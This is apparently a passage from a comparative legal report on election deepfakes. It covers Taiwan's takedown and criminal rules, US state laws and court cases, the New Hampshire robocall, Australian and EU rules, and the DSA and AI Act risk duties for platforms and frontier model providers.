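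Article 51-3 of Taiwan's Public Officials Election and Recall Act lets a candidate have a deepfake removed without going to court. Under the Act as Taiwan's Presidential Office promulgated it in July 2026, the candidate in the running example would proceed as follows:

1. The candidate fills in a form, pays a fee and asks the police to examine the clip.
2. If the police find that it is a deepfake, the candidate sends their findings and a written request to each service that carries it, with a copy to the election commission.
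3. Each service has two days from receiving the request to restrict access to the clip or remove it. A broadcaster must stop airing it.
4. Each service keeps the clip, its network usage records and its information on anyone who commissioned the posting for six months. If there is a lawsuit, it keeps them until three months after the final judgment.

A service that doesn't act in time faces a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about US$6,400 to US$318,000), and the authorities can fine it again if it still doesn't act. The maximum fine for failing to keep the records is NT$2 million or twice the advertising fee.

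Candidates can use the procedure from the official announcement of the election until the day before the vote. The two-day deadline runs from the candidate's request, not from the posting, and the Act sets no deadline for the police examination. A candidate who finds a clip three weeks before the vote probably has time to get it removed. But if the clip appears on the Thursday before a Saturday vote, a platform could lawfully leave it up until the polls open.

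Only the person shown in the deepfake can use the procedure, and only if they are standing in the election or are the target or lead proposer of a recall vote. In July 2026 Taiwanese police looked into a video that allegedly used an AI imitation of President Lai's voice, but 三立新聞網 reported that the police did not force anyone to take it down. Lai was not a candidate in the local elections, so he could not have used Article 51-3.

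The Act covers "sound" and 影像, which can mean images in general or only video. After the 2026 elections, the head of the National Police Agency said that the law expressly covers only deepfake audio and video, and that its lack of rules on text and pictures might need correcting (林, 2026, *選舉期間警受理假訊息316案 移送188件、多集中FB與Threads*). The procedure therefore doesn't cover the contractor's 10,000 comments, and it may not cover a fake photograph.

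### Whether a generator has to respond

Article 51-3 lists three kinds of recipient: broadcasters, internet platform providers and "internet application service providers". The article does not define the third term, which may cover a website that turns prompts into videos, since such a website is an application that people use over the internet.

However, the rest of the article indicates that the duty probably does not apply to the provider in the running example. The service must remove or restrict access to sound or images that have been published on it. A video generator that returns a file to one customer has not published anything, and deleting its own copy would not affect the copies on social media.

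The answer changes if the generator has a public gallery or lets customers share a clip through a link to the provider's own website. The provider is then publishing the clip much as a video platform does, and a candidate could send it a request. It would also have to keep the clip's usage records, which might help identify the contractor. A provider that wants to stay outside Article 51-3 would benefit from checking whether its product has either feature.

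The article does not require a provider to refuse the next request for a similar clip. After every platform has removed the confession, the contractor could order a second version with the candidate in a different tie. The candidate would need to have the new clip examined too if a platform insisted.

### The crime of spreading a deepfake

Article 104 makes it a crime to spread rumours or falsehoods that could harm the public or another person, with the intent of getting a candidate elected or defeated. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or seven if the offender does so by distributing, broadcasting or otherwise showing people a deepfake of the candidate. Acting for profit increases the sentence by up to half and allows a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million. The contractor, who works for money, could therefore face up to ten and a half years, before any increase under the Anti-Infiltration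 Act.

The legal research centre of Taiwan's Supreme Prosecutors Office (最高檢察署法學研究中心) examined the offence in *AI生成或深度偽造（Deepfake）影音、圖片、文字妨害選舉公正性案例研究*, a set of case studies written after the 2023 amendments. The falsehood must be a deliberate invention, so a person who had reasonable grounds to believe the claim was true does not have the required intent. Prosecutors must show a danger of harm, but not that the harm occurred or that the candidate lost.

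The courts have disagreed about when the Article 104 offence can begin. In a 2000 case the Supreme Court counted only the official campaign period, which was ten days for legislators in 2024. Most courts now count from the candidate's registration. Prosecutors prefer this because the narrower reading would exempt smears spread between registration and the campaign period. On either reading, a smear that spreads before the target registers is not a crime under Article 104, though it may be defamation.

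Making a deepfake is not enough to commit the offence, because each of the listed methods involves showing it to people. The provider could still be liable under the general Criminal Code for helping someone commit it, but only if its staff foresaw the crime and continued anyway.

In the 2026 campaign, some of the people prosecutors pursued had only shared material. Taoyuan prosecutors indicted a man surnamed Cheng on 19 November over the fake audio clip of Puma Shen and asked for a year in prison, according to *散播沈伯洋收回扣深偽影音！ 桃檢火速起訴求刑1年* (詹, 2026). In the clip, an imitation of Shen's voice admits to taking kickbacks on American arms purchases. Prosecutors say Cheng saw it on a Facebook page shortly after midnight on 30 October, downloaded it and posted it to Threads at about 12:30 without checking it.

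In their account, the prosecutors do not identify who made the clip. On that account, the defence could also argue that failing to check a recording is different from knowing that it is false. In another case, a man who admitted reposting a fake image of Shen received a two-year deferred prosecution on condition that he attend legal education sessions, according to Focus Taiwan's *Man who reposted fake photo of Puma Shen granted deferred prosecution* (2026).

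### How the system performed in 2026

Before the campaign, critics feared that deepfake cases would overwhelm the police. In July, Hsu Hsin-ying, a KMT legislator running for Hsinchu County magistrate, pointed out that only the central Criminal Investigation Bureau had the software to examine deepfakes, although candidates would naturally go to their local police station. Hsu asked what would happen if more than a hundred cases arrived on one day in the final week of the campaign, CNEWS (2026) reported in *揭「AI深偽抹黑」鑑識漏洞*.

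The expected rush of requests for examinations did not happen. 東森美洲電視's *查賄移送逾1712人！內政部點名2亂象擬修法* (2026) reports that the bureau examined 21 suspected deepfakes during the election period, 13 of which concerned the election law. Although there were 19,100 candidates, only two of these examinations were ones that candidates had paid for under Article 51-3.

Two requests are too few to show whether the procedure works, but they suggest that candidates did not find it very useful. One likely reason is that they had faster options. Central News Agency's *Taiwan to Set Up Deepfake Response Centers for Year-End Local Elections* (2026) reports that prosecutors had set up disinformation centres that could directly ask platforms to remove material. The government channel that Shen's campaign used got the fake audio removed in 73 minutes. 三立新聞網 reported that on the same day the interior minister, Liu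 Shyh-fang, urged candidates to send deepfakes to the police so that platforms would remove them within two days.

Some campaigns invoked the law without going through every step. In September the team of Chen Su-yueh, the DPP candidate for Changhua County magistrate, reported deepfakes running as paid advertisements. It demanded that the platforms remove them within two days under the Act, according to Newtalk. As the Act is worded, the two days start only when a platform receives a request with the police findings attached. A demand made on the day of the complaint would therefore have had no legal force by itself, though a platform might still comply.

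The informal route depends on the platforms' own rules, and the platforms do not always agree with the police. The police asked platforms to take down 57 items of online disinformation, and the platforms had removed 27 by early December. Another 29 were still being followed up, and the authorities blocked the domain in the remaining case.

Deepfakes were a small part of the total. The police handled 316 disinformation cases of all kinds and referred 188 of them, involving 249 people, to prosecutors. Newtalk's *全國選舉假訊息共受理251件 直轄市長占14件* (2026) reports that, of the first 251 cases, 78 concerned candidates for village or neighbourhood chief and only 14 concerned mayors of the six largest cities. About a third of the 251 did not involve the internet. These were mainly anonymous leaflets, campaign literature and defamation, which a rule for AI companies would not have affected.

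Finding the source of an image was harder than removing a copy. 林 reports that police traced accounts spreading suspected sexual images of a candidate to addresses in South Korea, India and Singapore. The operators had used data centres and virtual private networks there to hide their identities.

The Interior Ministry now wants to study requiring platforms to remove false information generally, under a procedure modelled on the one for deepfakes, and to check the identity of social media account holders. In July, a scholar at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University proposed that anyone who uses AI to imitate another person in political content should have to label it, CNA reported. That duty would also fall on the user of the model.

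### American state laws

The United States has no federal law on deepfakes of candidates, but Public Citizen counted 28 states with election deepfake laws at the end of 2025. Texas and California passed the first in 2019.

Most of these laws permit a deepfake if it carries a clear label, but a few, including those of Minnesota and Texas, forbid labeled deepfakes too. The laws usually apply for a period before an election, from 30 days in Texas to 120 days in California's 2024 legislation. Depending on the state, the candidate can ask a court to stop the distribution, the authorities can impose fines, or prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Many of the laws exempt satire, news reporting and broadcasters that carry a campaign's advertisement.

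These laws normally forbid distributing deepfakes. Texas punishes anyone who creates a deepfake video with intent to harm a candidate and causes its publication within 30 days of an election. The provider's model arguably creates the confession, but the provider neither publishes it nor intends the harm. New Hampshire's 2024 criminal law covers creating a deepfake as well as distributing it, but the person must act knowingly and for a purpose such as defaming or embarrassing the victim, which describes the contractor and not the company whose software the contractor used.

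### *Kohls v. Bonta*

Christopher Kohls, who publishes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a parody of a campaign advertisement in July 2024. It used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to make her call herself the ultimate diversity hire. Kohls labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without the label. Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed two bills, which Kohls immediately challenged. The satirical site the Babylon Bee and the platforms X and Rumble brought related cases.

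AB 2839 barred people from knowingly and maliciously distributing a materially deceptive AI-made or altered depiction of a candidate in the 120 days before an election, and any recipient could sue. Satire was lawful only if it carried a disclaimer in text at least as large as the largest other text in the video. Kohls said the disclaimer would fill the screen on his video.

In October 2024 federal judge John Mendez in Sacramento blocked nearly all of California's AB 2839, and in August 2025 he struck it down. The law restricted political speech because of its content, so the state had to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mendez accepted that deepfakes pose real risks to elections, but he found that the law went well beyond defamation, which the state may already punish, and covered speech that merely might harm a candidate's prospects. He also said the state had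 not shown that rebuttals and voluntary labels would be inadequate. He held the compulsory disclaimer on parody unconstitutional because it would obscure the humor.

California argued that the law covered only deliberate deception, which resembles defamation and fraud, and that it protected voters' ability to trust what they see. The running example, a faked confession to a crime, is the kind of case that best supports this argument, because it is not a joke and would probably be defamatory in any state. But the law also covered Kohls's parody, which weakened California's argument.

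AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million Californian users to remove certain deceptive material about candidates within 72 hours of a report and to label other material. Candidates and prosecutors could seek court orders against a platform, but not damages. In August 2025, Mendez held that Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms hosting users' content, overrode AB 2655 because the California law treated platforms as publishers of what their users posted. He did not need to decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment.

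The reasoning on AB 2655 would not automatically protect a model provider, because its own model generated the content. The reasoning on AB 2839 is more useful to a provider. If a state may not ban people from distributing deceptive videos of candidates as broadly as AB 2839 did, an equally broad ban on using an AI model to generate them would be hard to justify.

### Minnesota and Hawaii

Minnesota makes it a crime to disseminate a deepfake, or agree to do so, within certain periods before conventions and elections. The offender must know that it is a deepfake or recklessly disregard the possibility, lack the consent of the person shown, and intend to injure a candidate or influence the result. A first offence normally carries up to 90 days in jail, and a repeat offence within five years up to five years.

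Kohls also challenged this law, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared his video. In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend the law, without deciding whether it was constitutional. The law defines a deepfake as something so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. Minnesota argued that this definition excludes labelled parody, and the judge agreed that Kohls had therefore not shown that the law threatened him. Franson had waited 16 months to sue, which undermined the claim of urgency. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal later that year.

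Minnesota also damaged its own case by submitting an expert declaration on the dangers of deepfakes that cited nonexistent studies. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception, had drafted the declaration with help from a chatbot. Provinzino excluded it.

X filed a broader challenge in April 2025, arguing that Section 230 overrides the law and that the threat of prosecution would push a platform to remove any political video it was unsure about. Neither argument depends on whether one creator's videos are obvious jokes.

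In January 2026, a federal judge struck down Hawaii's restrictions on election deepfakes in a similar case brought by the Babylon Bee. The Hawaii and California laws both let people avoid liability by adding a disclaimer, so a labelling option does not guarantee that a law will survive a court challenge. Disclosure rules limited to paid campaign advertising may be easier to defend, because courts have long accepted that voters have an interest in knowing who is paying for a message.

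### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The message told Democrats to stay at home and save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant then working for a rival candidate, Dean Phillips, had commissioned the calls. Kramer paid a New Orleans magician, Paul Carpenter, $150 to make the audio, which Carpenter did with ElevenLabs's voice-cloning tool. A Texas company placed the calls, and Lingo Telecom, a telephone carrier, put them onto the network. Phillips's campaign said it had known nothing about them. Kramer later said he had wanted to warn people about AI.

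The chain is close to the one in the running example, with an AI provider at one end and a carrier in place of the social network, and the authorities treated its links very differently:

| Who | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Commissioned the calls | $6 million federal fine for falsifying the caller's number; acquitted of all state criminal charges in June 2025 |
| Paul Carpenter | Made the audio | No known penalty |
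| ElevenLabs | Made the voice tool | No known penalty; suspended the account |
| Lingo Telecom | Carried the calls | $1 million settlement with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) |

Both federal penalties were for caller ID violations, not for the deepfake itself. Kramer was penalized for displaying someone else's number. American carriers attach a digital signature to calls that indicates how confident they are that the caller may use the number shown, and Lingo was penalized for giving these calls the highest rating without properly checking. Lingo's direct customer was the Texas company, not Kramer. The settlement required Lingo to verify its customers more carefully.

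Lingo paid because telephone rules gave it a specific duty to check, even when it was dealing with an intermediary. ElevenLabs had no equivalent duty. It acted voluntarily when it suspended the account behind the audio, as Bloomberg reported in January 2024, and when it later began to block imitations of some leading politicians' voices.

The New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of suppressing votes and impersonating a candidate. The defence had argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it, so the acquittal is weak evidence of how a jury would treat a deepfake in a general election. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on automated calls. That law, too, puts the duty on the caller, who generally needs the recipient's consent.

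### Congress and the effort to override state laws

Two bills in Congress would address the gap. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, whose sponsors include the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and the Republican senator Josh Hawley, would ban people from distributing deceptive AI-made audio or video of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. The AI Transparency in Elections Act would require disclaimers on political advertisements generated or substantially altered by AI. A Senate committee approved both in May 2024, but Congress does not appear to have passed either. Neither would make the provider in the running example liable for the confession.

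The NO FAKES Act, which does not appear to have become law, would give everyone a right over digital copies of their own voice and likeness, and make companies liable for products designed primarily to produce copies without permission. A general video model would not meet that test, but an app advertised as a way to make any politician say anything might. The bill has exceptions for news, commentary and satire.

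The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Candidates therefore have a federal remedy against sexual deepfakes, but not against a deepfake that shows them confessing to a bribe.

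The Trump administration has tried to reduce the states' role. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered too burdensome, and states with those laws could lose some federal broadband funding.

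An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Election deepfake laws also seem an unlikely first target, because the order mainly concerned rules for AI developers, and most of these laws regulate what people publish. But the order also told officials to draft a federal law that would override state laws. It exempted child safety and states' own use of AI, among other subjects, but not elections.

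The White House's legislative proposals of March 2026 would matter more to model providers. One is that states should not penalise AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If Congress enacted it, a state could still prosecute a contractor who used a model to make an illegal deepfake, but could not fine the model's provider for it. Congress has not enacted it, and the state laws remain in force except where courts have blocked them.

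### Australia

South Australia appears to have been the first Australian state to ban deepfakes in election advertising. Its 2024 amendments forbid electoral advertisements that use AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not, unless that person has consented. An advertisement made with consent must disclose the use of AI. The maximum fines are in the thousands of dollars, far below Taiwan's. The ban first applied to a state general election in March 2026.

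The rules build on a South Australian law from 1985 against misleading political advertising, under which the electoral commissioner can ask advertisers to withdraw material and publish a retraction. Such requests work reasonably well against a registered party with a name and an office, but much less well against a contractor abroad, who might also argue that an unpaid post from a fake account is not an advertisement. The person responsible for the advertisement is liable, not the company whose model made it.

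The Australian Capital Territory has had a law against misleading political advertising since 2021, which covers false advertisements regardless of how they are made. Other states have mostly relied on narrower rules against misleading voters about how to cast a ballot.

Federal law has the same limitation. Section 329 of the Commonwealth Electoral Act forbids publishing material likely to mislead electors "in relation to the casting of a vote". The High Court held in 1981 that this phrase covers the act of voting, such as how to fill in the ballot paper, rather than the reasons for choosing a candidate. Publishing a deepfake that gives the wrong polling date would be an offence, but publishing the faked confession would not.

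Australia's federal government introduced a bill on truth in political advertising in November 2024, but it lapsed before the 2025 election. A year later David Pocock, an independent senator, proposed a bill that would let anyone, not just candidates, complain to the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, about deepfakes made of them without their consent. Pocock's bill does not appear to have passed.

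### EU member states

The EU requires marks and labels on deepfakes but leaves bans on election deepfakes largely to its member states. Several have general laws that would cover the confession:

- **France** punishes anyone who publishes a deepfake of a person without consent, unless it is obviously AI-made or says so. The maximum is two years in prison if they publish it online. In the three months before national elections, a judge can also order a halt within 48 hours to false claims that somebody is spreading deliberately, artificially and on a massive scale.
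- **Italy** created an offence in 2025 of spreading AI-made or altered content that shows a person without consent, deceives viewers and causes unjust harm. It carries one to five years in prison. The same law raised the penalties for using AI to deceive citizens in the exercise of their political rights.
- **Poland** lets a candidate ask a court to ban false election material, and the court has 24 hours to decide. The rule predates generative AI and covers text as well as video.

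In 2025, Denmark's government proposed using copyright law to give people a right to demand the removal of realistic imitations of their face and voice. Like the French, Italian and Polish laws, the proposal is aimed at publication.

Poland's procedure would help the candidate in the running example more than Taiwan's in one respect, because it could also cover the comment alleging that the candidate had closed a hospital. A Polish judge could rule within a day, but the order would work only if someone obeyed it, and the contractor's fake accounts would have no address where it could be delivered.

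## Risk assessment duties for platforms and large models

A removal order covers one clip, and the contractor can have a replacement made within minutes. The EU has therefore added duties that apply to a whole product. The largest platforms and search engines, and the companies behind the most capable AI models, must assess and reduce the risks their products pose, including risks to elections. In the running example, one statute puts these duties on the social network that carries the faked confession, and another puts them on the provider whose model made it.

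### Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act

The strictest rules in the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to services with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). The European Commission designates each qualifying service as a "very large online platform" or a "very large online search engine".

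Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a designated company to identify and assess the systemic risks that arise from its service, from "related systems" and from the way people use them. It must do this every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Article 34 list in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* includes negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security. The company must also consider whether people could manipulate the service with fake or automated accounts.

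Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds, such as changing its recommendation algorithm or prominently marking deepfakes. An independent auditor checks compliance each year, and the company must publish its risk reports, though it may remove confidential details.

These duties require companies to take care rather than achieve a particular result. A network that never considered faked confessions could be in breach even if none appeared, but carrying the confession for a day does not necessarily break Article 35. Only the Commission can enforce these two articles against designated services, and it can fine a company up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to *The Commission takes the lead*, by the Benelux law firm Loyens & Loeff.

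Opinions differ on whether the risk assessments have changed much. The first official report on recurring risks, which drew on the platforms' own data, found that they generally managed risks effectively, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies "massive risks" on online platforms*. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress on elections in the company reports published in November 2025. Both groups have lobbied for stronger election safeguards, but their comparison of one year's reports with the next tests progress more directly than the official report's general verdict.

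### The 2024 election guidelines

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) describe what Article 35 might require around a vote. They recommend a dedicated team for each election, including people who know the country and its language. Measures should start one to six months before the electoral period and continue for at least a month afterwards. The guidelines also recommend that platforms direct voters to official information and label accounts that foreign states control. Because these are recommendations, a company may choose other measures, but it would have to show that they work.

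The guidelines' section on generative AI distinguishes services used to create content from those that spread it. A service that spreads AI content should label it clearly and adapt and enforce its terms and conditions accordingly, according to a summary by EUbusiness. A service that generates content should make it identifiable, for example with watermarks, and base its answers on reliable sources, according to The Decoder's *EU outlines possible safety guidelines for generative AI in elections*. The guidelines also recommend red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system produce misleading election material before it is released. They recommend that companies measure how accurately the system answers questions about voting and warn users that it makes mistakes.

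The guidelines come close to specifying a responsible election chatbot, but they are addressed only to designated services. Smaller companies may use them as inspiration. A provider whose video model is not part of a designated service could lawfully ignore all of them.

### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. As of 6 November 2026, no other standalone chatbot was on the list.

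The legal basis for ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) is its ability to search the web. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it responds to users' queries, including by searching. But much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million users counted are those of the search function, a fraction of the total. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would then have to assess too. They also think that Article 34 covers the model's design more broadly, because training data and the ranking of sources affect what search users see.

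The scope of the designation matters in the running example because the contractor asks for comments in the voices of local people, which requires no web search. If OpenAI were the provider and the designation covered only search, its risk assessment could leave out the contractor's requests. If the chat function is a related system, OpenAI would have to consider the mass production of fake voters as a risk to elections. A business's use of the model through an API resembles a search engine even less. The Commission has not yet published its decision, so the scope remains unsettled.

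OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply and must assess risks to electoral processes, among others, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI will also have to give vetted researchers access to data, undergo audits and publish a repository of the advertisements it shows. Researchers could then use more than their own test questions to study which sources ChatGPT cites about candidates.

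The DSA can also cover a chatbot that is part of a platform or search engine the Commission has already designated. In 2024 the Commission demanded information from Microsoft about generative AI in Bing, including the risk that its errors and deepfakes would mislead voters. In January 2026 it opened a case on whether X had properly assessed the risks of building the chatbot Grok into its platform. The case, described in the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), concerns sexualised images rather than elections. But it also covers whether X sent the Commission a risk report before deploying Grok's functions, and that question would apply equally to an election risk.

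### The Romanian case

Călin Georgescu, an independent who had polled in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. According to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026), Romanian authorities sent the European Commission classified documents describing mass disinformation campaigns on TikTok that bot networks had allegedly amplified. On 5 December the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve relevant data. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the vote the next day, and on 17 December the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok.

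In the proceedings, the Commission is examining TikTok's recommendation system, including the risk that coordinated fake accounts or automated tools exploit it, and TikTok's policies on political advertising and paid political content. The Commission also suspects that TikTok did too little about the regional and linguistic aspects of national elections, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*. The Commission has not accused the makers of any AI tool.

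Some of the evidence suggests a breach. The campaign group Global Witness found that TikTok's "For You" feed gave Georgescu far more prominence than his rival Elena Lasconi. DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* cautions that users' own behaviour, rather than malign actors, might explain part of the gap. TikTok later reported that a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, had tried to promote Georgescu and the AUR party with mass comments. Even a network that large does not prove a breach, because TikTok can argue that it found the accounts by taking reasonable care.

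The Commission has not reached even a preliminary conclusion on the election charges. In January 2026 it was still collecting facts, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). On 8 October, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission was still requesting evidence from TikTok and that more could come from other European elections.

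The Commission lists five later sets of preliminary findings against TikTok, none of which concerns elections. They cover advertising transparency, researchers' access to data, addictive design, children's safety and, in November 2026, "rabbit holes" of content about sadness or body image. *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, from the Nordic law firm Schjødt, describes the findings on advertising transparency and data access.

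Some delay is normal under the DSA. The Commission took about 19 months to fine the shopping site Temu and about 28 to fine AliExpress. But it issued preliminary findings after nine months for Temu and 15 for AliExpress, while the Romanian case has none after nearly two years. Romanian members of the European Parliament called the pace unacceptably slow and asked for rapid response mechanisms instead of findings after the fact. TikTok changed how it detects and labels political accounts before Romania repeated the election in May 2025, so the proceedings may have had an effect even without a decision.

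### The AI Act's duties for the most capable models

Risk assessment duties under the DSA depend on how many people use a service, while those under the AI Act depend first on how powerful the model is. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations) to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing a systemic risk. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks.

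Such a provider must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce risks at EU level. It must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect the model against theft. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Unlike Article 50's marking duty, they also apply to a developer that only publishes a model's weights. In the running example, the chatbot's model probably crosses the threshold, but the video model might not, because training video models typically takes less computing power.

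A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, separate from the code on marking, sets out how to comply. Its safety chapter lists four risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means enabling someone to use persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The code mentions damage to democratic processes as a possible result.

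For each of the four, a signatory proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It writes scenarios of how the model could cause the harm.
2. It tests the model, normally with independent outside evaluators as well as its own staff.
3. It compares the results with risk levels that it defined in advance, and does not release the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.
4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, with its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.
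5. It keeps monitoring the model after release.

The company decides what level of manipulation is unacceptable. It could, for instance, release a chatbot after concluding that it writes persuasive comments but adds little to what a cheap troll farm already does. That conclusion might be correct, since the contractor mainly gains speed and low cost from the chatbot. To account for scale, the company would have to test what one person can produce with the model in a week, as well as how persuasive a single message is.

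The duty to report serious incidents does not fit election interference well. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as deaths, serious damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Only the last could describe the contractor's campaign, and the provider would have to decide whether deceiving voters infringes their right to vote freely. If it decided that the campaign was a serious incident, the code would give it up to 15 days to make a first report, but in the running example the abuse team discovers the campaign only seven days before the vote.

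The AI Act is also meant to avoid duplicating the DSA. Under its recitals, a model inside a designated platform or search engine is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding risk duties if the company has complied with the DSA, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. OpenAI may therefore be able to use one assessment to meet some of its duties under both laws.

### What the companies have published

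The code requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The full documents go to the AI Office. Outsiders therefore know much less about manipulation tests than about tests for biological weapons, which companies describe at length.

Google has published the most explicit commitment. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a capability threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks in April 2025. It said it would deal with persuasion through usage rules, such as a ban on political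 campaigning, and by investigating misuse. Three months later OpenAI signed the code, which obliges it to assess manipulation for models it offers in the EU, even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Research on persuasion suggests that the computing threshold is a poor guide to this risk. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British participants discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to about 50 per cent more persuasive, and a small open-weight model trained this way was about as persuasive as GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model. A contractor could therefore build an effective persuader from a model far below the AI Act's threshold. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

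### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking Article 50 and, as a percentage of turnover, half what the DSA allows.

It does not appear to have fined anyone under these powers yet, and it would not normally act over one customer's account. If the provider had tested for manipulation, documented the results and investigated suspicious accounts promptly, the contractor's success would not by itself be a breach. A provider that had never tested for manipulation would be in a much weaker position, even if no foreign state had ever used its model.

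### Systems meant to influence votes

The AI Act separately lists "high-risk" systems, including those "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote. The entry excludes tools whose output voters do not see directly, such as software that plans a candidate's travel. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

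From then, the provider of such a system must manage its risks throughout its life, check the quality of its data, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider must also assess whether it complies with the Act and register it in an EU database. An app advertised as a way to win over undecided voters would clearly count as such a system.

A general chatbot may not qualify as high-risk, because the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, as stated in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. If the provider markets a general assistant and forbids election campaigning in its terms, influencing votes is not its intended purpose, even if customers often use it that way. European Partnership for Democracy's *Is election integrity integral to the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) notes that deepfakes, general-purpose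 AI and chatbots mostly fall into the Act's limited-risk category, which offers the least protection. One could argue that a company that knows millions of people ask its chatbot how to vote, and tunes its answers accordingly, cannot avoid the classification by forbidding that use in its terms. The Act's wording favours the company, at least until its own documents describe election advice as a feature.

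Anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The contractor would arguably do this by setting up a chatbot to swing an election, and would then be running an unregistered high-risk system. That would be another breach by the contractor, but the original provider's only new duty would be to cooperate with the contractor.

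Since February 2025 the Act has also banned selling or using an AI system that relies on purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to decide and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A prosecutor could cite the faked confession against the contractor, but would struggle to prove that the clip changed a vote and that the changed vote was a significant harm. The ban fits the contractor better than the provider, because a general model doesn't use such techniques until a customer asks for them.

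The different EU rules cover different products:

| Product | DSA risk duties | AI Act systemic-risk duties | High-risk rules from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large social network | Yes | Only if it also provides a model above the threshold | No |
| ChatGPT's search function | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, for the model behind it | Probably not |
| Access to a leading model over an API | Probably not | Yes | Not unless the seller offers it for influencing votes |
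| Video generator on its own website | No | Only if the model is above the threshold | Probably not |
| Small app sold to campaigns to persuade voters | No | No, though the maker of the underlying model may have them | Yes |

### Tests of chatbots that advise voters

A chatbot could also affect an election without a foreign operator, through its answers to voters. In October 2025, shortly before a Dutch parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot. The authority used two established Dutch voting guides to create voter profiles that matched the positions of particular parties, then asked the chatbots which party suited each profile.

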